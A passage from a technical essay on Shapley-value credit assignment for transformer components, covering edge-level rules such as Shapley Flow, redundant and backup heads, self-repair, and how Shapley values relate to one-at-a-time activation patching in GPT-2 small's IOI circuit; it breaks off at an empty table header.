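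At the first step all the scores are equal, so every component is intact to the same degree, as on the diagonal path of the Aumann–Shapley value. In expectation, one step of plain gradient descent gives integrated gradients up to a constant shift, with each point on the path weighted by how often the method draws the corresponding budget. Further training moves off the diagonal because components with high scores stay intact at small budgets. The method then measures the other components in networks where the most useful ones are already present.

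The final scores rank the units by importance but do not sum to the output. Arora and colleagues consider this an advantage, citing a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that any complete and linear attribution method, such as the Shapley value, can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes.

On MIB's official leaderboard, *Matryoshka attribution* scored 5.6, and the next best method scored 1.95. A circuit that exactly reproduced the model's logit difference at every size would score about 1, so much of the 5.6 comes from subnetworks with a larger logit difference than the intact model. Training favours these subnetworks because it maximises the logit difference. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing which components to leave out, but it may not reflect how much each component contributes in the intact model.

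Arora and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the benchmark's score and say that large circuits dominate it. They added a measure called compactness, which tracks how often a circuit favors the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, their method either beat integrated gradients or came close, depending on the type of component. The different methods also ranked attention heads fairly similarly, and the disagreement with the weaker gradient methods was mostly about MLP blocks.

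## Assigning credit to edges and paths

EAP-IG and the other gradient methods can score the connections between components. The ablation games described so far score only the components themselves, and they let the components join in any order. But a network computes in sequence, with each component using the outputs of earlier ones, and the ordinary Shapley value ignores that structure.

### A chain of two heads

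Suppose head A finds a name in the input, head B reads A's output and passes the name on to the prediction, and the name can't reach the prediction any other way. The logit difference is 1 when both heads are intact and 0 otherwise. Each head has a Shapley value of 1/2, because whichever is added second raises the logit difference from 0 to 1. Two heads working in parallel would get the same values if the output needed both, so the values don't show that one head feeds the other.

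The whole effect passes through each of the chain's three edges (input → A, A → B and B → output), so cutting any one of them removes it. But if these edges are the players in an ordinary game, each gets only 1/3 of the credit, because the output needs all three. Inserting another head that only copies the signal would lower each edge's share to 1/4. In a game where the heads are the players, it would lower each head's share from 1/2 to 1/3, although every part of the chain would still carry the whole effect.

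The alternative is to give every edge in the chain the full effect of 1. A cut is a set of edges that separates the input from the output, and the whole effect has to cross every cut. Each edge in the chain is a cut by itself. Credits should therefore add up to the total effect across a cut, but not along a path. For the same reason, values from separate games in each layer can't be added across layers.

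### Shapley Flow

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) developed this idea into a full attribution rule. It divides f(x) − f(x′), the change in output between a background input x′ and the input of interest x. For a language model, x′ could be the corrupted prompt and x the clean one.

In Shapley Flow, the players are edges. Each edge sends its source's current value to its target, which uses the source's background value until then. An edge may have to send several messages, because its source can change more than once. A set of edges therefore isn't enough to describe the network's state, so a coalition is a partial history that lists the messages in order.

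1. Give every node its background value, then switch the input to x.
2. Choose a random order for the outgoing edges of each node.
3. Follow the first edge from the input, update its target, and continue along that node's first edge until the path reaches the output.
4. Credit the change in output to every edge on that path.
5. Go back to the last node with an untried edge and repeat until no paths remain.
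6. Average the credits over all possible orders.

The chain has one path, which changes the output from 0 to 1, so all three edges get 1. The three-head game, in which C needs the name from either A or B, has two paths.

| Edge | Credit if A's path comes first | Credit if B's path comes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input → A | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A → C | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Input → B | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
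| B → C | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C → output | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last edge carries two messages in each history, but only the first changes the output. A head's credit is the sum of the credits on its outgoing edges, so A and B get 1.5 each and C gets 3. In the ordinary game they get 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The new credits sum to 6, twice the logit difference, because the effect passes through two layers of heads.

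Wang and colleagues call a cut an explanation boundary because everything on the output side of the cut can be treated as the model being explained. They prove that Shapley Flow is the only rule that satisfies four axioms.

- **Efficiency:** the credits of the edges that cross any boundary sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Linearity:** the credits for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the credits for each model.
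- **Dummy player:** an edge that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Boundary consistency:** an edge that crosses two boundaries gets the same credit from both.

Boundary consistency rules out some histories. Suppose A and B both feed C and D. If A's message reaches C and B's message reaches D before any other message arrives, the network is in a state that restoring A and B one at a time could never produce. The algorithm avoids such states by following each message to the output before starting the next. Together with efficiency, boundary consistency also makes the credit entering a node equal the credit leaving it.

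### Applying it to a network's own graph

Wang and colleagues built Shapley Flow for causal graphs of input features. In their opening example, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, which affect whether the pavement is wet and therefore slippery. A method that ignores the graph gives the season no credit if the model doesn't use it directly. With real data, the graph is hard to know. For a health survey of 9,932 people, Wang and colleagues drew one from their own knowledge and called it an oversimplification.

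Networks don't have this problem, because the architecture determines the graph. Wang and colleagues mention that a model can be expanded into its own graph, but they don't test the method on neurons or heads. Doing so would require separate copies of each component's output, since one later head may already have the component's clean output while another still has the corrupted one. Edge patching already does this in transformers, where each head's input is a sum of earlier outputs.

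The number of paths is a bigger obstacle for Shapley Flow. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP block or around it. This gives 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths over 12 layers, and a single history follows all of them. A circuit of ten heads in ten different layers has only 1,024 paths, so Shapley Flow is feasible for a small circuit that another method has already found.

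In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that Shapley Flow's credits, summed over all features, don't equal the change in output, and that it gives intermediate features no credit for their own influence. Blood pressure, for example, depends on age but also varies for other reasons. Wang and colleagues deal with this by adding a noise node to each feature. Sun and colleagues' alternative, DAG-SHAP, restores edges only in orders that follow the graph and lets each change spread downstream.

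On the two-head chain, DAG-SHAP would give 1 to the edge from the input to A and 0 to the others, because A's clean input determines everything after it. In any network whose activations depend only on the input, all the credit would likewise go to the edges that leave the input. The objection therefore matters for input features but not for heads, because nothing outside the network affects heads except through the input.

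### Restricting coalitions with a graph

Another approach keeps the components as players and uses the graph to change which coalitions or orderings count.

Roger Myerson proposed the **Myerson value** in 1977 for players who can cooperate only if a graph connects them. As Selçuk and Suzuki explain, it is the Shapley value of a restricted game. If the graph splits a coalition into separate pieces, the coalition's score in this game is the sum of the scores its pieces get alone. The two-head chain is connected, so each head still gets 1/2.

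If A, B and C form a line and the score is 1 whenever A and C are both intact, the ordinary Shapley values are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. In the restricted game, A and C score 0 without B to connect them, so each player gets 1/3. The Myerson value is also fair in the sense that removing a link changes the values of the two players it joins by the same amount. Here, removing the link between B and C lowers both of their values from 1/3 to 0.

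The restriction makes sense for traders who can't meet without a go-between. In a network, however, we measure the score of A and C with B ablated. If A and C still work, the signal has a route around B that the graph leaves out, so the restriction contradicts the ablation result. If they don't, the ordinary game already gives their coalition a score of zero, so the restriction is redundant.

A graph can also save computation. In *Efficient Interpretation of Deep Learning Models Using Graph Structure*, Li, Dvornek and colleagues (2018) scored regions of an image or brain scan using only coalitions of neighbouring regions. They prove that the result equals the full Shapley value if each region is independent of its non-neighbours, given any of its neighbours. On an image of the digit 8, corrupting the highest-scoring regions lowered the predicted probability by 0.89, compared with 0.20 for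 regions chosen one at a time. They did not compare their values with full Shapley values. This shortcut is less applicable to transformers, because the residual stream connects every head to all the heads in later layers.

The **Owen value** gave 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5 in the three-head game with A and B grouped. Rozemberczki and colleagues define it using orderings in which the members of each group are consecutive. If the groups are layers, the researcher restores all the heads of one layer before moving to another. The layers come in random order, so the two heads in the chain still get 1/2 each.

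The grouping does provide a check on sampled Owen values. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) notes that the Owen values in a group sum to the group's own Shapley value in the game between groups. The paper uses this for features grouped by event, but it holds for any groups. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so computing exact Shapley values for its attention layers takes 4,096 evaluations. A researcher can then sum the sampled Owen values of the heads in each layer and compare the total with that layer's exact value.

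*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) allows any weighting of the orderings, including weightings that put causes before effects or effects before causes. Partial knowledge of the causal order is enough, because all orderings consistent with it can be weighted equally. In a census model that predicts income, sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status and other features that come after it in the causal order.

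For components, the result also depends on what happens to later heads when the researcher restores an earlier one. In the usual ablation game, absent heads stay at their baselines, while in ordinary denoising they recompute their outputs from their current inputs. The table shows both versions of the two-head chain.

| | Absent heads stay at baseline | Absent heads recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither restored | 0 | 0 |
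| Score with A restored | 0 | 1 |
| Score with B restored | 0 | 1 |
| Score with both restored | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Values when A always comes first | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Values when B always comes first | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The ordinary Shapley values are the same in both versions, but the asymmetric ones are reversed. Frye and colleagues give credit to root causes by putting them first in the ordering, which works because they fill in missing features with values consistent with the known ones. With fixed baselines, the same ordering gives all the credit to the last head. A paper that reports asymmetric values for heads therefore has to state the ordering and how it treats absent heads.

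### Attention flows

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that attention flow, a graph-based score that Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, is already a Shapley value. The method treats each token at each layer as a node and each attention weight as the capacity of an edge. A standard algorithm then finds the maximum flow through the graph. A token's score is the amount of flow that leaves its node.

The proof assumes a game whose players are tokens at a single layer. The value of a coalition is the flow through its members, computed only once, on the whole graph. Adding a token to any coalition therefore raises the value by exactly that token's outflow, so the token's Shapley value equals its outflow. The proof excludes players from different layers because the same flow crosses every layer, as in the chain, so their scores would sum to more than the total.

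Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that attention flows are Shapley values, but only for a game that is additive by construction. Any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of the game in which each coalition scores the sum of its members' numbers. The axioms hold, but they are not evidence that attention flow measures what the model uses. They suggest, for example, that if a token has flow in one layer but none in the next, the model must have finished extracting its information. That follows only if flow measures information, which the proof doesn't show. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct.

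Their paper also argues that leave-one-out effects can't be Shapley values unless the players are essentially irrelevant. Its own flow game is a counterexample, because removing a token lowers the value by its outflow, which is also the token's Shapley value.

The maximum flow may not be unique. Suppose two tokens can each send one unit of flow, but both must send it through a later edge that can carry only one unit. The tokens' outflows could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or anything in between. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that such ties are common and concluded that the scores are not well defined. They add a penalty that grows without limit as an edge's flow approaches zero or its capacity, which makes the solution unique and gives each token 0.5 in the example. Recomputing the maximum flow for every coalition would also give each token a Shapley value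 of 0.5, because either one can fill the later edge alone.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht then tested the scores by masking the highest-scoring tokens in five text classification datasets. When the capacities were plain attention weights, masking lowered the predicted label's probability less than masking the tokens chosen by integrated gradients on all five datasets. Multiplying the weights by their gradients gave the best results on four of the five. Both versions are Shapley values of their own flow games, so being a Shapley value did not determine which was more useful.

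*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extends the proof to decoder-only models, the type used for most text generation, by computing a separate maximum flow for each token. In all these games the players are tokens. Standard attention flow averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer, so it can't assign credit to individual heads.

### Query, key and value as players

*Circuit Fingerprints* uses exact Shapley values for one step in scoring edges. The players in each game are the query, key and value channels of a single head, so there are only eight coalitions. Evaluating a coalition requires recomputing only that head's output. For GPT-2 small, this takes 1,152 single-head computations per pair of prompts.

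The method first passes the two possible answers, such as "Mary" and "John", through the model separately and takes the difference between their final-layer representations as a direction. A head's importance is how far its output moves along this direction when the prompt changes from corrupted to clean. The method scores a coalition by the same movement, rather than by the model's logit difference, with clean activations only in the coalition's channels.

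For each channel, the method also computes the fraction of the head's relevant input that comes from each earlier component. The edge's score is the head's importance times a weighted average of the three fractions, with the channels' Shapley values as weights. For example, suppose the query, key and value account for 60%, 30% and 10% of a head's importance, and an earlier head supplies 50%, 0% and 20% of their signals. The edge between the two heads gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 32% of the later head's importance. The weights have to sum to 1, but the printed formula uses the raw Shapley values, which sum to the head's importance, so it multiplies by that importance twice. The weights are labelled ratios in the accompanying algorithm, which suggests that the program normalises them.

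On the IOI task, *Circuit Fingerprints* found the same important heads in layers 9 to 11 of GPT-2 small as EAP-IG did. Judging by the channel values, the query mattered most for name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and the key for S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

The table shows how far the behaviour of circuits built from the top edges is from the full model's on the IOI task, averaged over circuit sizes. Lower values are better.

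| Model | EAP | EAP-IG | *Circuit Fingerprints* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The method performed about as well as EAP on three models and worse on GPT-2 small, and it never matched EAP-IG. It doesn't need gradients, but it covers only the last token position and ignores normalisation layers. The experiments don't include a version that weights the three channels equally, so it is unclear how much the Shapley values contribute to the result.

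### The cost of scoring every edge

Very little work estimates full Shapley values for the edges of a circuit. Shapley Flow's experiments concern input features, and *Circuit Fingerprints* calculates Shapley values only for the channels within each head. *Mechanist* (2026), which surveys interpretability methods, describes two ways to find circuit edges, EAP-IG and ACDC. ACDC tests and removes edges one at a time. The survey lists SHAP only as a source of evidence about inputs.

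Estimating Shapley values takes far more computation for edges than for heads. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so one random ordering takes about 32,000 evaluations, compared with 143 for its heads. The 400 orderings that gave a reasonable standard error for heads would take 13 million evaluations for edges, and would still be too few because the values would be much smaller. If the edges' values sum to a logit difference of 3, the average is about 0.0001. If an edge's marginal contributions vary as much as those in the example for heads, the standard error is again 0.001, ten times the average value. Reducing it to 0.0001 would take 40,000 orderings, or 1.3 billion evaluations, each over a whole set of prompts.

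Truncating the orderings, as Neuron Shapley does, would save most of the computation, but the estimates would only cover nearly intact networks. A researcher can instead use EAP-IG to choose a dozen edges and compute their exact Shapley values with 4,096 evaluations. These values depend on whether the rest of the network stays intact, as in a game among a few selected heads.

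## Redundant and backup components

Which heads stay intact during an ablation matters most when some of them can do the ablated head's job. The Shapley value then divides the credit for that job among the components that can do it, so each component's share depends on how many there are.

### Credit shared among copies

Suppose 20 heads all write the right name into the output, and any one of them alone raises the logit difference by the full 3. If a researcher restores the heads in random order, the first copy gets all 3 and the later ones get nothing. Each copy comes first in 1/20 of the orderings, so its Shapley value is 3/20 = 0.15. In general, each of n copies gets 1/n of the credit. A head that adds 0.2 whatever else is intact therefore ranks above every copy, although removing all the copies together lowers the logit difference 15 times as much as removing that head.

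Other common scores do no better. A copy's leave-one-out effect is zero. Its Banzhaf value is about 0.000006, because it adds something only when all 19 other copies are missing, which happens in one coalition out of 524,288.

The 20 Shapley values still add up to 3, but only a researcher who already knows which heads are copies can pick out the values to add. The sum also shrinks if another head depends on the copies, as head C depends on the two name finders in the three-head game. With n name finders, C gets the full 3 whenever at least one of them comes before it, which happens in n out of n + 1 orderings.

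| Number of copies | Value of C | Value of each copy | All copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2.86 | 0.007 | 0.14 |

C does the same thing in every row. Splitting a component can also lower the values of others. Suppose the single name finder has two halves, C needs both, and the researcher counts each half as a separate player. The output then requires all three players, so each gets 1, and C's value falls from 1.5 to 1. Moving from heads to smaller units can therefore change the values of components that aren't split.

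### A dormant backup

Exact copies are an extreme case of redundancy. Often one component performs a task and another takes over only when the first is missing. Suppose the logit difference is 3 with the primary head alone, 2.7 with the backup alone, 3 with both and 0 with neither. The primary adds 3 to the empty coalition and 0.3 when the backup is already in place, so its Shapley value is (3 + 0.3)/2 = 1.65. The backup adds 2.7 to the empty coalition and nothing when the primary is in place, so its value is (2.7 + 0)/2 = 1.35.

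The table compares these values with other measures, assuming that the backup writes nothing to the output while the primary is intact.

| Measure | Primary | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.3 | 0 |
| Effect of removal with the other head frozen at its normal output | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| Solo effect | 3 | 2.7 |

The Shapley value assigns the backup 1.35, or 45% of the logit difference, although the backup contributes nothing on this prompt. If the primary is missing with probability q, the backup contributes 2.7q on average, and the Shapley value averages this over all q from 0 to 1 with equal weight. If the primary failed only 1% of the time, the backup's average contribution would be 0.027.

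### Whether the backup deserves the credit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, gives a reason to credit backups. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone reproduces the model's output, but an account that omits one can't predict what happens when a researcher removes the other. The paper's completeness criterion therefore requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when any subset of the circuit's components is removed. Both circuits in this example run on every prompt, unlike a dormant backup. In either case, anyone who wants to delete a behaviour has to deal with the backup too, because removing the primary alone can leave most of the behaviour intact.

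The argument against crediting the backup is that the intact network doesn't use it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, note that such an ablation never happens in ordinary use. They ask whether the responsible component is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the ones that compensate for its loss, and they suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality may help. In a standard puzzle from that field, two people throw stones at a bottle. The first stone breaks it, and the second would have broken it a moment later. The theory counts only the first throw as a cause because, if we hold fixed that the second stone hits nothing, the bottle would have survived without the first throw. The table row with a frozen head comes from the same calculation, and the primary gets all the credit.

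Rushing and Nanda (2024) note in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that if a network compensates perfectly for the removal of a primary head, that head could be irrelevant, or it could be important but replaceable. They also observe that the IOI backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, so a head that is inactive on one task may be active on another.

The frozen effect seems the better measure for explaining a single output. Predicting what further ablations will do requires accounting for the backup's capacity, which the Shapley value includes. A paper that reports 1.35 for a head should also report its leave-one-out effect of 0, so that readers know the credit comes entirely from networks where other components are already ablated.

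### Self-repair in language models

GPT-2 small has three main name mover heads for the IOI task. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that knocking out all three at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. The paper identifies eight backup heads, chosen because they had the most direct influence on the output after the knockout. Before the knockout, four of them already resemble name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy them. Another favours the repeated name, and the last seems to copy the subjects of clauses. The paper suggests that dropout during training made the model robust to missing parts.

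McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, a response they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

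The MLP response is a kind of erasure, so its game differs from that of a dormant backup. Suppose the primary adds 3, and an eraser cancels 2.7 of that but does nothing when the primary is missing.

| Intact components | Score with a backup | Score with an eraser |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Primary only | 3 | 3 |
| Backup or eraser only | 2.7 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value of the primary | 1.65 | 1.65 |
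| Shapley value of the backup or eraser | 1.35 | −1.35 |

Removing the primary component from the intact network lowers performance by 0.3 in both games, and the primary's Shapley value is also the same in both. Only the sign of the other component's Shapley value distinguishes the two games.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text. They compared how much each head directly added to the correct token's logit with how far that logit fell when they ablated the head. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution.

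Part of the repair came from normalisation. Before a transformer computes its predictions, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Suppose the signal for the correct token is 10 and the size is 5, so the logit is 2. Removing a head that supplies 1 of the signal would lower the logit to 1.8 if the size stayed the same. If the removal also shrinks the size to 4.6, the logit is 9/4.6, or about 1.96. This offsets nearly 80% of the expected drop, although no other component has changed its output.

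Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average. When they ablated one head in the small model Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most, the residual stream shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed. Either choice changes the value function, so a Shapley paper should state whether the normalisation was free to change.

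### Conditional co-ablation

Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model can't reveal a completely dormant backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) looks for heads that become important once a chosen set is missing.

1. Choose a primary set S, such as the three name movers.
2. Ablate each other head alone in the intact network and measure how much the predictions change.
3. Ablate all of S, then ablate each other head as well, and measure the further change.
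4. Score each head by the second measurement minus the first.

The method measures change as the squared difference in logits, adjusted for the intact model's probabilities. It takes 283 evaluations beyond the intact run for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small.

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be detected by any score built from a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network. In their example, the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the primary is intact and 0 otherwise, and b is the backup's activation. While q is 1, changing b does not affect the output, so the backup has the same gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant head. When q is 0, the output equals b.

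On the IOI task, the intact model's logit difference was 2.57, and removing the three primary heads lowered it by only 0.28.

| Heads ablated | Sum of their separate effects | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

These numbers are enough to compute Shapley values for the two groups, treating each group as one player and leaving every other head intact. Removing the primaries reduces performance by 0.28 when the backups are present and by 1.00 when they are absent, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.64. For the backups, the reductions are 0.30 and 1.02, which average 0.66. The two groups have nearly equal values, but dividing each value equally within its group would give each primary 0.21 and each backup 0.08. As a group, the backups are not fully dormant in the intact model,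 because removing all eight reduces performance about as much as removing the primaries.

Other heads also helped compensate. After the removal, the eight backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while the combined contribution of the 133 remaining heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39.

Gong and colleagues tested whether their score ranks the eight known backups above the other candidates. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5.

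| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of each head after removing the primaries | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The subtraction matters because some heads are important both before and after the removal. The ranking is still imperfect. Its first eight heads include four of the eight backups, and its first 20 include six.

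One intact-state score, based on how strongly each head's output size correlates with that of the primaries, did reach 0.93 without any ablation. The proof does not cover this score because it uses information about pairs of heads. The comparison with intact-state scores also favours methods that remove the primaries, since the eight labels came from an experiment that removed the same ones. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five weak name movers using only the intact model. Their method scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablations.

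Several controls support the result. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for depth and the damage they cause, gave an average score of only about 0.40. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the score to 0.983, so rescaling did not produce the signal. Gong and colleagues also removed the primaries while freezing the eight known backups at their normal outputs so that they could not compensate, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that the method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

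The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests in GPT-2 small with four kinds of primary heads, the score's average rank correlation with measured repair was 0.12. In eight other models, ablating the primary heads together with heads the score selected did more damage than ablating them together with random heads. However, the score's average advantage over random selection was no greater than that of a gradient method that used only the intact model.

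### One removed set and all coalitions

Conditional co-ablation tests each head in a single network, with only S ablated. In a Shapley game among all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the coalition missing only the three primaries and the candidate has a weight of about one in 69 million. A backup joins before all three primaries in a quarter of the orderings, but on average only about a fifth of the other heads have joined by then. The S-inhibition heads that direct it to the right name are probably missing, so the backup's marginal contribution may be small even though it would work well in a nearly intact network.

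The two methods also weight interactions differently. Before squaring, the growth in a head's effect is the full sum of its interactions with the members of S. In the dormant-backup game, that growth is 2.7, whereas the Shapley value gives the backup half of it.

Conditioning requires the researcher to choose the set S beforehand, and a wrong choice gives a misleading list. A Shapley value needs no such choice, but it doesn't show which component a backup replaces. When the circuit is known, a game among the three name movers and eight backups needs only 2,048 evaluations and keeps all the other heads intact. The ten-head game of Aghilar and colleagues included the three name movers but none of the backups.

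### Backups or standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the backup response is already present in the intact model, and that ablation reveals it rather than switching it on. If a component switched on only when another failed, its contribution would stay flat along their dose scale until the primary signal fell below some level. They instead found a proportional response in 68 of the 81 downstream directions, which is evidence against such a switch. Fifty-two of those directions contributed more as the primary signal weakened, and they call these counterweights. Many counterweights opposed the correct verdict in the intact model, like the eraser in the game above. One in Gemma-2-9B lowered the verdict's margin by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 at an extreme dose.

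They repeated the test on the IOI circuit by gradually swapping the signal in two of the three name movers, heads 6 and 9 of layer 9. Seven of the ten circuit heads in the last two layers responded linearly, and all seven compensated for the change. The strongest response, with a slope of −0.89, came from a negative name mover, a head that lowers the score of the name it attends to. The next steepest slope was −0.13. The third name mover, whose signal was not swapped, was also among the seven, so a primary head can compensate for other primary heads.

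A backup that contributes nothing in the intact network and fills in gradually has a negative slope, so a negative slope does not prove that a head opposed the answer before the primaries were weakened. Experiments by Gong and colleagues support a gradual response. When they weakened the primaries in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose by 3.6 to 3.9% of its original value at each step. This is evidence against a sudden switch, but the stronger claim that a head already opposed the answer in the intact network fits the negative name mover better than it fits every backup.

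The two papers disagree about head 6 of layer 10. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed all three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope indistinguishable from zero after swapping two of them. The difference in interventions may explain this disagreement. It may also explain why normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in Ahmad and colleagues' factual tests, since replacing a signal with its opposite does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting it does.

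Components also oppose each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was an exception, so this pattern does not explain its name movers.

If a backup contributes more the further an ablation pushes the primary from its normal dose, the backup's Shapley value depends on the ablation method. Suppose the backup contributes 1 − λ, where λ is the primary's dose and the normal dose is 1. In a two-player game, the backup's Shapley value is the average of its contributions with the primary intact and ablated. Mean ablation sets λ to about 0, which gives the backup a value of about (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Swapping in the signal from the opposite prompt sets λ to −1, which gives (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

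## Comparing Shapley rankings with one-at-a-time patching

Most circuit studies patch one component at a time, without building coalitions, and rank the components by the change in output. This takes one extra run per component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that noising tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

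In the ablation game, noising component i gives its leave-one-out effect, v(N) − v(N \ {i}). Denoising gives its solo effect, v({i}) − v(∅), under a condition explained below. These are the terms for the largest and smallest coalitions in the Shapley average, which gives each of the n coalition sizes equal weight. The two effects therefore make up the whole average in a two-player game, but only 1.4% of it in a game among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

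### The three heads again

In the three-head game, the logit difference is 3 when C and at least one of A and B are intact, and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Solo effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

Judging by the leave-one-out effects, C does everything, but no head has any effect on its own. A changes the score only when it is added to C while B is missing, and neither test measures that case.

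Harsanyi dividends give the exact relation between the three measures. Removing i from the intact network deletes every dividend of a set that contains i, so

leave-one-out effect of i = Σ over all T containing i of d(T).

The solo effect of component i is d({i}), and its Shapley value is the sum of d(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain i. For C, the leave-one-out effect is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. For A, it is 3 − 3 = 0, because the trio's dividend cancels that of the pair {A, C}.

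The three measures agree in an additive game, where only single components have dividends. If pairs also interact but larger sets don't, the Shapley value is halfway between the leave-one-out and solo effects. This no longer holds when larger sets interact, because the midpoint gives each member of a trio half of the trio's dividend instead of a third. In the three-head game, the midpoints are 0, 0 and 1.5.

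The Shapley value lies between the two effects if a component's contribution only shrinks, or only grows, as other components join. A's contribution rises and then falls, averaging 0 with no other components present, 1.5 with one and 0 with two. Both effects are therefore 0, while A's Shapley value is 0.5.

### When both tests belong to the same game

Noising and denoising measure the same game only if the players include every route through which the change of prompt affects the output. Suppose the players are the 12 heads in one layer. The residual stream also carries information past these heads, and that information is clean during noising but corrupted during denoising, so the same coalition has different scores in the two tests. Adding the residual stream that enters the layer as a thirteenth player makes both tests measure the same game. The three players in *Circuit Fingerprints*,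 a head's query, key and value, meet the condition because a head has no other inputs.

Another mismatch arises when one player's output is another's input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words into the answer. Denoising the neuron fully restores the answer, because its clean activation comes from a run in which the head copied "Nobel". In an ablation game where the head is missing, the neuron would compute its activation from the head's baseline output and would not produce the answer, so its solo effect is zero.

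If C reads the outputs of A and B in the three-head game, denoising any one head gives 3, just as denoising restored the full effect in the two-head chain. All three solo effects are still zero. To measure a head's solo effect in such a game, the researcher runs the clean prompt, holds all the other players at their baselines and lets the head compute its own output. This takes one run per head, as denoising does.

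### The interaction effect in patching

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse the gap between noising and denoising. They call it the interaction effect. For a component M, it combines four outputs:

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, M clean) − Y(clean, M corrupted) + Y(corrupted),

where Y(corrupted, M clean) is the output on the corrupted prompt with M's clean activation copied in. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus this interaction.

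The four outputs are the scores of a game with two players, M and its bypass, which is everything that reaches the later layers without going through M. For an attention head, the bypass is the residual stream entering its layer plus the other heads in that layer. Because these two players cover every route, M's Shapley value in this game is the average of its noising and denoising effects. The interaction is the Harsanyi dividend of the pair.

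Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts. Their corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. The table also shows the average of the two effects for five heads.

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Noising effect (rank) | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
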